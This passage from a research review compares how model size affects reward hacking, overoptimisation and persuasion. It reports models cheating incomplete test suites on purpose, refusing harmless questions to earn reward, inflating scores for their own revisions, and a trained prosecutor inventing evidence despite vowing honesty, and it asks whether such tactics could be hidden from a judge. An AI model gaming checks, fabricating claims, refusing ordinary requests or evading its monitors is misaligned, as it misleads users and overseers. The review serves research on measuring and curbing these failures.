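Chance could also have moved the peaks, because each combination of policy and judge appears to have had only one training run, and the ratings fluctuate. In one run with a 4B judge that had no special training, the policy's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. A difference of 20 or 30 steps between two peaks would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between steps 130 and 320 is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the order is consistent across the sizes.

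Policy size alone wasn't enough to produce an early decline, since the same 8B policy improved almost to the end of training when a direct judge of the same size supervised it.

### Larger and better judges

Larger judges also helped. The table shows the average of the five highest gold ratings in each run, which is less sensitive to chance than the single highest rating.

| Policy | Judge | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
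|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Replacing a 4B direct judge with a 14B one raised the 4B policy's rating by 163 points, almost as much as doubling the policy's size did. So it can help to use a judge much larger than the model it trains. With reasoning judges, most of the improvement came between 4B and 8B, and the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one.

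Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations they had tested with both kinds of judge. In that fit, doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points for direct judges and 119 for reasoning judges. Doubling the judge's size is associated with gains of 136 and 116 points, respectively. The formula has six adjustable numbers for only 16 results, so it summarizes these runs but could easily fail to predict new ones.

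The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on human stories at every size, yet they produced the lower-rated policy in seven of the eight pairs of runs. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also lead to a worse policy. One version of the 4B judge matched the gold judge's verdicts 79.2% of the time and trained a better policy than a later version that matched them 82.3% of the time. A developer who chose between these two versions by their accuracy on existing texts would have picked the one that trained the worse policy.

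In 2022, Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same error on test data would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this in their experiments. However, their reward models all gave a single score and were all trained in the same way, so the idea may hold among reward models of one kind but fail across different kinds.

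The benefit of a larger reward model is one of the more consistent results. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models from 3M to 3B parameters and kept the policy at 1.2B. Larger reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward and slower declines, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models of 9B and 32B and found modest gains from the larger one, mainly on reasoning tasks. Using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers gave much larger gains, so the training may not have made full use of what the reward models had learned.

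Even with a better judge, a policy can still exploit whatever the judge's criteria leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. For each question, the judge had a checklist of what a good answer should contain. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models from different companies as a reference.

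With the weak judge, the medical model increasingly earned undeserved credit. At each stage, the researchers looked at the checklist items that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. All three reference models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The reference models then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one. They chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the checklist, but the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model covered more topics, but its answers were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded getting facts right or leaving bad material out. A reward that counts likes has a similar gap if it subtracts nothing for insults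 or invented numbers.

### What the gold ratings leave out

The results of Raychev and colleagues are less certain than the word "gold" suggests. Their gold judge learned from votes on human-written stories, and its 79% accuracy applies only to those stories. Nobody tested whether its scores still matched readers' judgments once the policies' stories had changed.

In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak shared the same opening line, which is the clearest sign of trouble. The gold judge rated this policy higher than the one trained by the matching reasoning judge, even though it repeated lines more often. A person who read a dozen of these stories would notice the repetition at once and might stop voting for them.

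All the judges and policies also belong to one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when stories become unusual, a trained judge may revert to the preferences of the model it was trained from. The gold judge and the direct proxies might then agree because they share those preferences, rather than because either predicts what readers like. This could also inflate the apparent benefit of size, since a 14B judge may resemble a 32B one more closely than a 0.6B judge does. The researchers propose testing for this by comparing the gold judge with the model it was trained from, on both human stories and the policies' stories.

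They also used a 235B Qwen model to check the difference between direct and reasoning judges. It compared 80 pairs of stories from 4B policies, with one story from each kind of training. The gold ratings imply that the policies trained by direct judges should have won about 60 comparisons, but they won 42, barely more than half. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the gold judge's ratings were used to choose which stage of each run to test, which favoured stages that the judge happened to overrate. The 235B model also had different instructions, and it isn't necessarily closer to human taste.

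This check did not include policies of different sizes, so the ranking of the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B policies depends entirely on the gold judge.

### Larger policies with a fixed reward

Gao and colleagues had made a simpler comparison of policy sizes, using GPT-3 models. They optimised a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. Results were similar with a 3B reward model.

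Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster. One explanation they consider is that this kind of training mostly changes how often a model writes things it could already write. If a larger model differs mainly in imitating good human answers more accurately, it would start with better answers but would not exploit the reward model's mistakes any more than a smaller model would.

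With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models didn't seem to need much less data to get past that point, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI. The main weakness of their result on policy size is that they compared only two sizes, which can't reveal much of a trend. They also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that are.

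The 2022 and 2026 results may seem to conflict because the two studies measured progress differently. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps. If an 8B policy moved faster, it could peak at an earlier step but still at the usual distance. However, the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved less far in the same number of steps, so the two kinds of training may also affect large models differently.

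The higher ratings of large policies in the Reddit study are also consistent with the smaller gains in the earlier study, because a model that starts higher can finish higher while improving less. Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains for larger policies at a much greater scale, when they trained policies of 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters with a reward model of fixed size. Many of their tests used mathematics, science and programming questions with definite answers. Large models already get more of these right, so their smaller gains may only mean that they had less room to improve.

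### Small models and simple tricks

Some experiments have found more overoptimisation in small models. In a 2024 study of DPO and related methods, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With the same penalty settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO.

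The smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that a summary's length predicted the reward DPO implies for it much better in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones, and in many human preference datasets the preferred responses tend to be longer.

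The same thing happened when a strong penalty kept a model close to its starting point, so a 6.9B model that can change only a little may also learn the crudest difference between good and bad summaries. If the winning posts in a social media dataset tend to contain more exclamation marks or more outrage, a small or tightly restricted model might learn that and little else. This is speculation, because the experiment measured only length.

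DPO also makes it hard to separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. It uses no separate reward model, so a 1B policy is in effect its own 1B reward model. The policy's rapid decline could come from weakness at generating responses, at scoring them, or both.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward separate and still found less hacking in larger policies. Their models answered questions about images and were supposed to refuse dangerous questions. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so the easiest way to score well was to refuse harmless questions too. A 235B model judged which answers counted as hacking. The hacking rate fell with each increase in size, from 42.6% for the 2B model to 33.2% for 4B, 19.1% for 8B and 18.3% for 32B.

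Even so, reinforcement learning made the 32B model worse overall, with the 235B model rating 54.9% of its answers as worse than those it gave before the training. A reward that also compared answers with reference answers cut the 32B model's hacking rate to 11.9% and improved its answers on average. With that reward, even the 4B model hacked less often (16.6%) than the 32B model did without the comparison.

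The trend with size also depended on the training method. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test with a reward of 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at every size from 2B to 8B. With a similar method called RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%. The rate fell sharply only with DAPO, another related method, from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. A researcher who tested only one of these methods could have concluded that size helps a great deal or that it makes no difference.

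Policy size made no clear difference to hacking in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. They repeated the training with 7B, 14B and 32B policies and the weak judge. The larger policies gave better answers, according to the three reference models. But at every size, the share of newly credited items that all three reference models rejected started at about 39% and rose by around 25 percentage points. Each size had only one training run, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

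### A size threshold in coding tasks

Large models hacked more in a study of programming tasks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, and so pass a test that compared its answer with the correct one without solving the problem. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

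After the same amount of training, 8% of the 1.5B model's programs were hacks, compared with 48% of the 7B model's and 65% of the 14B model's. Models with 7B to 8B parameters from two other families had rates similar to the 7B model's, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's models.

Beigi and colleagues think that a model must understand a loophole before it can exploit it regularly. They showed each model existing programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without being correct. The 1.5B model rarely answered all three questions well, even at the end of training. In its main run, the 14B model gained these abilities one after another, then began hacking frequently at around step 164. Early on, it described its trick as a legitimate solution. By step 140, in one example, it wrote that its program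 did not solve the problem and submitted it because it would pass the tests.

This explanation is plausible, but three model sizes are weak evidence for a threshold. The hacking rate could rise gradually across the large gap between 1.5B and 7B. The 1.5B model might also have found the loopholes with more training, since even the 14B model started using them often only late in its run. The 7B figure seems to come from a model without instruction tuning, and the 14B figure from a model with it. Instruction tuning improved the models' understanding of the loopholes at a fixed size, so it may account for some of the increase from 48% to 65%.

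Size may have had opposite effects in these experiments because the tricks required different amounts of skill. Refusing every question or writing a longer summary takes no skill, so a small model can do it, and may have few better ways to earn the reward. Cheating on a set of tests takes some knowledge of how the tests work. A larger model has that knowledge, so it is more likely to find a trick by chance, which training can then reinforce.

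Engagement rewards probably allow both kinds. Any model that can write a post can make it angrier or exaggerate a number. It takes more ability to work out from a few messages that a particular user is lonely and will reward flattery. If the explanation is right, small models might be capable of crude clickbait and larger ones might add subtler manipulation, but none of these experiments tested that.

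### Training and reasoning at a fixed size

Models of the same size can also differ greatly in how much they hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models multi-step tasks with tools and counts how often they take improper shortcuts. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. R1-Zero had far more reinforcement learning and hacked substantially more on the same tasks. Size can't explain that difference, but the extra training also made R1-Zero better at reasoning, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of capability.

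*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares models that reason before answering with models that don't. When the reward was fake and easy to exploit, the reasoning models learned to exploit it sooner, but both kinds eventually did so almost all the time. With a realistic reward, the reasoning models used fewer bullet lists and did not clearly exploit length more, but their use of engagement bait (text meant to keep the user talking) increased more.

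That last result is especially relevant to chat assistants trained on approval, because it suggests that more capable models may replace obvious tricks with ones that are harder to spot. A developer who measured only length could easily conclude that the reasoning models were safer.

More optimisation sometimes improves results. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the weight of DPO's penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Rafailov and colleagues had seen performance fall when they loosened the same kind of penalty too far. The story experiment may not have reached the point where performance falls, or the steady supply of new comparisons may have delayed the decline. A comparison that uses the same penalty and number of steps for every model size could therefore measure a small model while it is still improving and a large one after it has peaked, or the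 reverse.

### Quality loss and toxicity

Larger policies usually produce better text than smaller ones trained on the same reward, but they often gain less from the training and can still lose much of that gain if it goes on too long. Whether larger policies hack more depends on the task, the judge and the training method. A larger judge is a more dependable improvement than a larger policy, as long as it judges what the developer wants.

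We can't extend this conclusion to toxicity, because none of these experiments compared how toxic the text became at different model sizes. The reward hacking they observed, such as opening a story with a stale line or cheating a program's tests, isn't toxic in itself. Beigi and colleagues found that as a model learned to exploit loopholes, it also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions, but they tracked this during training, not across sizes.

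Even the Reddit study can't show whether larger models write more toxic text. Its gold judge predicts votes, so it might score an increase in toxicity as an improvement. If readers on a forum prefer cruel jokes, a policy that gets better at writing them will earn a higher gold rating.

Models of different sizes may also start from different levels of toxicity. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that several earlier studies found that smaller models often produce less toxic text. Those studies cover what models write in general, not the effects of training on engagement, but the starting level can change the result of that training.

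In an invented example, 1% of a small model's posts are toxic and 2% of a large model's are. Both models train on a reward that gives toxic posts a one-point advantage, with a KL penalty weight of 0.5. According to the tilting formula, this multiplies the odds of a toxic post by about 7.4 in each model. The small model's toxic share rises to 6.9% and the large model's to 13.1%, so the gap between them grows from 1 percentage point to about 6. The larger model did not exploit the reward any more than the smaller one, but a researcher who compared only the final rates, or only the rise in percentage points, would conclude that it did.

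## Model size when the model revises or selects text without training

A developer can also optimise text without training the model that writes it. The model can write a post, read how people responded and write another, or it can write twenty posts and have a scorer pick one. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this, even with commercial models that outsiders can't train.

More capable models have usually overrated their own revisions less in experiments on essays and other revised work, but hardly any of these experiments varied size alone. The evidence that best isolates the effect of size comes from research on political persuasion, in which larger models changed people's minds more and got more facts right than smaller models given the same chat training.

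### Feedback in the prompt

A model's output depends on its prompt, which can include its earlier drafts and people's responses to them. Suppose the prompt contains three posts about a bombing, with 12, 40 and 310 likes. The model can look for what sets the third post apart and write a fourth like it. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes models improving their answers in this way from numerical scores alone. Written feedback gives the model more guidance, but mistakes in that feedback can build up over successive revisions.

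The effect of such feedback normally ends with the conversation, unless the developer saves what worked as a permanent instruction, which then affects every later text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a system that identified defects and explained its findings. After an automatic change to the system's instructions, a judge approved 80.0% of its explanations, up from 23.1%. The new instructions had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

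### Revising college essays

An early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), compared a model's scores for its own revisions with the opinions of human readers. It started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 for qualities such as grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay using this feedback, and the judge assessed the new version. Each run lasted five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in half of the runs, and GPT-4 did in the other half.

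The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay using the same guidelines as the judge, and nobody scored two versions from the same run.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human raters agreed that the grammar kept improving, but their scores for the other qualities levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few rounds.

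In one GPT-3.5 run, small changes raised the scores of an essay about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up to practice. The first revision mostly rephrased the essay, but the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. When the judge asked for more reflection, the author changed some wording and added two sentences about what the student had learned about leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so the scores were noisy as well as inflated.

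The inflation depended on how many past rounds the two copies could see, which was either one or three for each. When both saw the same number, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without any history, gave scores close to the human ones.

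Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same history misinterpret the guidelines in the same way. That can't be the whole explanation, because the copy without any history should have made the same mistakes, yet it didn't overrate the essays. A judge with its own earlier advice in its context may also reward an essay for following that advice, but this doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one.

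The gap was smaller when GPT-4 filled both roles. GPT-4 overrated the essays in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose too. Pan and colleagues say that stronger models may be less susceptible to this kind of reward hacking, and they leave the effect of scale to future work.

That caution is justified, because GPT-4 was newer than GPT-3.5 and differed from it in more than size. The experiment also changed the author and the judge together. A better author may write essays that deserve higher scores, and a better judge may score more strictly. Comparing only two models can't establish which of these differences narrowed the gap.

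### Revision with other models

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found similar inflation in translation. Models translated sentences into English, listed their own errors, and kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the last version. In one case, GPT-4 changed "four rats without diabetes" to "four non-diabetic rats" and made a few other small edits. It took 11 points off its first translation for errors and none off the later one. The original sentence was about four-month-old mice, so both versions were wrong, and a human rater took 11 points off each.

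After ten rounds, the human rater found no measurable improvement in translations from Yoruba by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. On a 25-point scale, GPT-3.5 overrated its translations by 19.6 points at the start and 21.9 at the end, and GPT-4 by 8.1 and 14.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger model can reduce this bias. GPT-4's scores were closer to the human scores throughout, but its error grew almost three times as much as GPT-3.5's, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had little room left to inflate its scores.

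Changes in score can also be noise. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B review 984 scientific papers and edit them in response, for up to ten rounds. When the model could make only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But when it reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% got a higher score and 28% a lower one, so much of the 36% was probably chance. Allowing the model to fabricate results didn't help, as 36% of papers still scored higher but 28% scored lower. It rarely did so, and mostly added material about methods instead. No people reviewed the edited papers, so some of the higher scores may reflect real improvements.

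*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared seven recent models. Each wrote projects that involved downloading a dataset, analysing it and writing a short paper. A model then graded each project on 26 criteria, and the model that wrote it revised it twice. Every model graded its own projects and those of every other model.

The average score rose from 59% to 76%. Models that had neither written a project nor seen its earlier grades gave projects revised with feedback 73% on average, compared with 65% for those revised without it. The loop therefore seems to have improved the work, at least judging by other models' grades.

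Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own final projects 37 percentage points higher than the other six graders did, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. Haiku also gave other models high scores and Opus gave them low ones, so general leniency explains part of this difference. OpenAI's two models hardly differed, with GPT-6 Sol scoring its own work 3 points lower than the other graders did and the less capable GPT-6 Luna 1 point lower. Alexander chose the models for their range of capability and cost, not their parameter counts, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about size.

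Fifteen of Haiku's 21 first projects earned a zero for presenting made-up data as real. When all seven models graded these first projects, Opus gave them 2% on average and Haiku gave them 54%. A developer who used Haiku as both writer and judge could easily have missed the made-up data, which was Haiku's most likely fault.

In *LLM Review* (2026), models revised stories using feedback from other models. Larger models' stories got higher scores from a language-model judge, but scored about the same as smaller models' stories on rule-based measures of novelty. The higher scores may reflect better writing that the rules couldn't measure, or a bias in the judge towards the style of larger models.

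### How many candidates to compare

Best-of-n selection doesn't need a conversation, so there is no shared history to distort the scores. Wahi points out, though, that drawing more candidates can expose rarer mistakes in the scorer. A larger model might write texts that exploit such mistakes more often or less often, so changing the model can change the risk even if the scorer and the number of candidates stay the same. But the two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared hardly differed in how much they exploited the scorer's mistakes.

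Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy they call hedging, which means limiting the selection to the point where the true reward is highest. The developer needs a sample of texts with both a proxy score and a true score. If r(u) is the average true reward of texts with proxy rank u (again from 0 to 1), best-of-n earns an average true reward of

∫ n·u^(n−1) × r(u) du

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which this average stops rising. It does so by solving

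∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

As an invented example, suppose that the 5% of posts with the most predicted likes are abusive and worth nothing to the developer, and that every other post is worth its rank in predicted likes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer selects the post with the most predicted likes from n candidates, the average true reward is n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1). This is 0.45 with one candidate, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.39 with sixteen, which is worse than not selecting at all. If another model wrote fewer abusive posts, so that they filled only the top 1%, the best number of candidates would be nine or ten. A developer who switches to a larger model would therefore need to choose the number of candidates again.

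A gentler method, soft best-of-n, picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is zero, and the top candidate is always chosen when λ is very large. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. It closely approximates the exponential tilting that a KL penalty produces, and it has only one setting to tune, the average number of candidates.

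The experiments used a 1.4B policy, 44M proxy reward models, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With the right settings, all three methods avoided the fall in true reward. If a proxy always disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was not to select. The experiments used only one policy size, so the results can't show whether larger models need more hedging. Hedging protects only what the developer counts as the true reward, so it doesn't prevent side effects.

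### Political persuasion at different scales

Researchers have measured how persuasive language models are across a wide range of sizes. Persuasion, like engagement, is an effect on real people, though changing someone's mind is not the same as getting a like. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages about US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' slight advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which smaller models sometimes failed to do.

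Scale had a clearer effect in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. The researchers measured scale by the computing power used in a model's initial training, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters.

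Researchers gave open models from 0.5B to 405B parameters the same chat training, so differences in that training could not explain the results. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion. There was no reliable trend among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

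The 2025 experiments also tested selection. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average across an 8B and a 405B Llama model. It raised the 8B model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched the older version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

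Selection helped the companies' own models much less, adding only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less variation to choose from. A small model with a good selector may therefore rival a much larger one, and the same selector may do little for a model that already writes well.

Persuasiveness also varies by developer among more recent models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first of the two experiments, every model was more persuasive on immigration than a video by a human advocate. Each company trains its models differently, so this ranking can't show an effect of size.

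### Persuasion by honest and dishonest means

A larger model that persuades more people may simply be arguing better. To call the extra persuasion harmful, we would also need evidence that the model achieved it by worse means, such as false claims or manipulation.

In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same chat training. Selecting for persuasion, however, lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy was less predictable among the companies' models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8B Llama model. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one.

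The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When told to use fabricated information, the 405B model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false ones. A larger model could therefore get a smaller share of its claims wrong and still tell each person more falsehoods, if it made many more claims.

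Using more facts doesn't help every model, however. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to argue with information, which cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly increased the effect of the other three models in that experiment.

Manipulation also needs to be measured separately. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people either discuss policy, money or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. Some versions of the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others had only a hidden goal. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. If larger models were more persuasive, that would therefore be poor evidence that they were more manipulative, and a model that used fewer manipulative tactics wouldn't necessarily have less influence.

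## Ways to reduce the side effects

A developer can penalise a model for tactics it shouldn't use, keep it close to the model it started from, or reward something other than an audience's first reaction. All three have reduced harm in experiments, but they usually also made the models less persuasive or engaging. Wei and colleagues published the fullest comparison in October 2026. They rewarded models for persuading a simulated juror, then tried several ways to stop them lying.

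### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

The study uses criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London, held between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can check whether a claim is invented. One model plays the prosecutor and makes three arguments for conviction. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and gives the probability of guilt after each argument. Training tries to maximise

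reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewards the model for laying out its answer correctly. Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4B and 8B parameters on 1,121 cases, and tested them on another 100. A neutral juror started with a belief of 0.5 and a stubborn one with 0.1.

After 100 training steps with the stubborn juror, the 4B model raised the juror's belief by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. The 8B model's average gain rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained 4B model gave false information in nearly every game with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games with the neutral juror.

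In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model told the juror about two items that were not in the evidence. One was a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from a public house, although no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

The juror was unusually easy to fool because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A real juror would have asked to see the video, but people scrolling through posts or advertisements often can't check a claim or don't bother to. The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented, but training on the reward made it ignore them.

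The results suggest that the prosecutor model could have done well honestly, but that the reward gave it no reason to be honest. The researchers listed 42 persuasion tactics and classed 11 as misaligned, including fabrication, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Across 8,800 games, after adjusting for how easy each case was and how the model was set up, those three were among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief. So were some acceptable tactics, such as logical argument. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any tactic changed the juror's mind.

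### No clear effect of size

After training, the 4B and 8B models were equally persuasive, and both fabricated far more than before. Wei and colleagues also trained a 14B model, starting with a prompt that listed the forbidden tactics. Like the smaller models, it became more dishonest when the reward counted only belief and did better with a penalty. They show the 14B results only as a graph, so we can't compare them precisely.

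These results count against the hope that a somewhat larger model will persuade honestly without being told to, but they aren't enough to establish a trend with model size. The stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, and both smaller models came close to that limit, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. The 4B model was also a newer release than the 8B one, which may be why it was more persuasive at the start.

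### Instructions and clean examples

The simplest remedy was to describe all 42 tactics in the prompt and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

Fine-tuning the prosecutor on clean examples helped more. The researchers collected 614 games in which a model had used no misaligned tactics. Misaligned tactics fell by 19.2% (4B) and 27.2% (8B) when the examples came from the prosecutor's own starting model, and by 45.1% (4B) and 16.4% (8B) when they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

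Once the researchers started rewarding belief again, the models quickly returned to misaligned tactics, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others at the same stage.

A model could state a rule in its reasoning and still break it. In a case about an assault on an attorney on November 3, 1849, the 4B model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then cited a letter that did not exist. It dated the letter November 1 but said this was a week before the assault. It also presented the letter as a threat by the defendant, although the words it quoted were a threat against the defendant.

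Instructions and examples are easy to add and are worth using when a model already behaves fairly well. However, they offer little protection if the model is then trained further on a reward that favours breaking them.

### A price for each tactic

Wei and colleagues next changed the reward itself. A judge checked each game for the 11 misaligned tactics, and the model lost 0.3 points for each one it had used:

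reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × (number of misaligned tactics)

This penalty is large enough that, with a stubborn juror, using three of the tactics would cancel even a perfect result. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned tactics fell by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. The reduction also carried over to two tasks the models had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

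The penalty also reduced the gains in persuasion. The models' effect on the juror's belief grew by 27.3% (4B) and 26.0% (8B), compared with about 76% and 132% after training without a penalty. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the reduction is clearly large.

Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples reduced misaligned tactics by 72.1% and 60.5%, and increased persuasion by 31.0% and 48.5%. Examples from the prosecutor's own starting model made almost no difference by the end. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen arguments the model already writes, and GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave it effective honest arguments that it would rarely have produced on its own.

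The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than distortive ones, such as fabrication. This may be partly because the formula counts each kind of tactic only once per game, so a model that has invented one piece of evidence can invent more without further penalty. The judge already lists every fabricated claim, so a developer could penalize each one.

Penalising lies makes most sense for a company that would suffer if people discovered them, such as a shop facing refunds or an advertiser facing a lawsuit. A political campaign might decide that the extra persuasion is worth the risk. But penalties may not always reduce persuasion as much as in the courtroom. For example, penalising the numbers that Qwen invented in El and Zou's social media posts might have reduced its likes only slightly.

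### Teaching a model to recognise fabrication

If a model invents evidence by mistake, teaching it to notice the mistake may be more useful than a penalty. To test whether models fabricate by mistake, Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked whether each was true. Claims from later stages were easier to identify as false, but models from later stages were worse at identifying them. They also did worse when asked during a trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked outside it. Some of the fabrication therefore seems to come from confusion rather than deliberate deception.

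The researchers then trained the models to tell real evidence from invented evidence, while still rewarding them for being believed. They included false items that changed one detail of a real item, and true items that were reworded, so that a model couldn't pass by judging length or style. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty improved the models' conduct without making them much better at spotting fabrications.

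### A penalty is also a proxy

A penalty works only on the harm a judge detects. Suppose an invented witness raises the juror's belief by 0.2, and the judge notices the invention half the time. The average penalty is 0.15, so lying still raises the average reward. Wang and colleagues call the general problem compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to a single score, so a valid argument and a fabricated one can score the same. Adding a penalty gives different scores to the arguments in some of those pairs, but not all.

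In the courtroom experiments, the same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the misaligned tactics at the end. If a prosecutor had learned to hide a tactic from this model, the model would have neither penalized nor counted it. The reported fall of more than half therefore covers only the tactics the model could detect.

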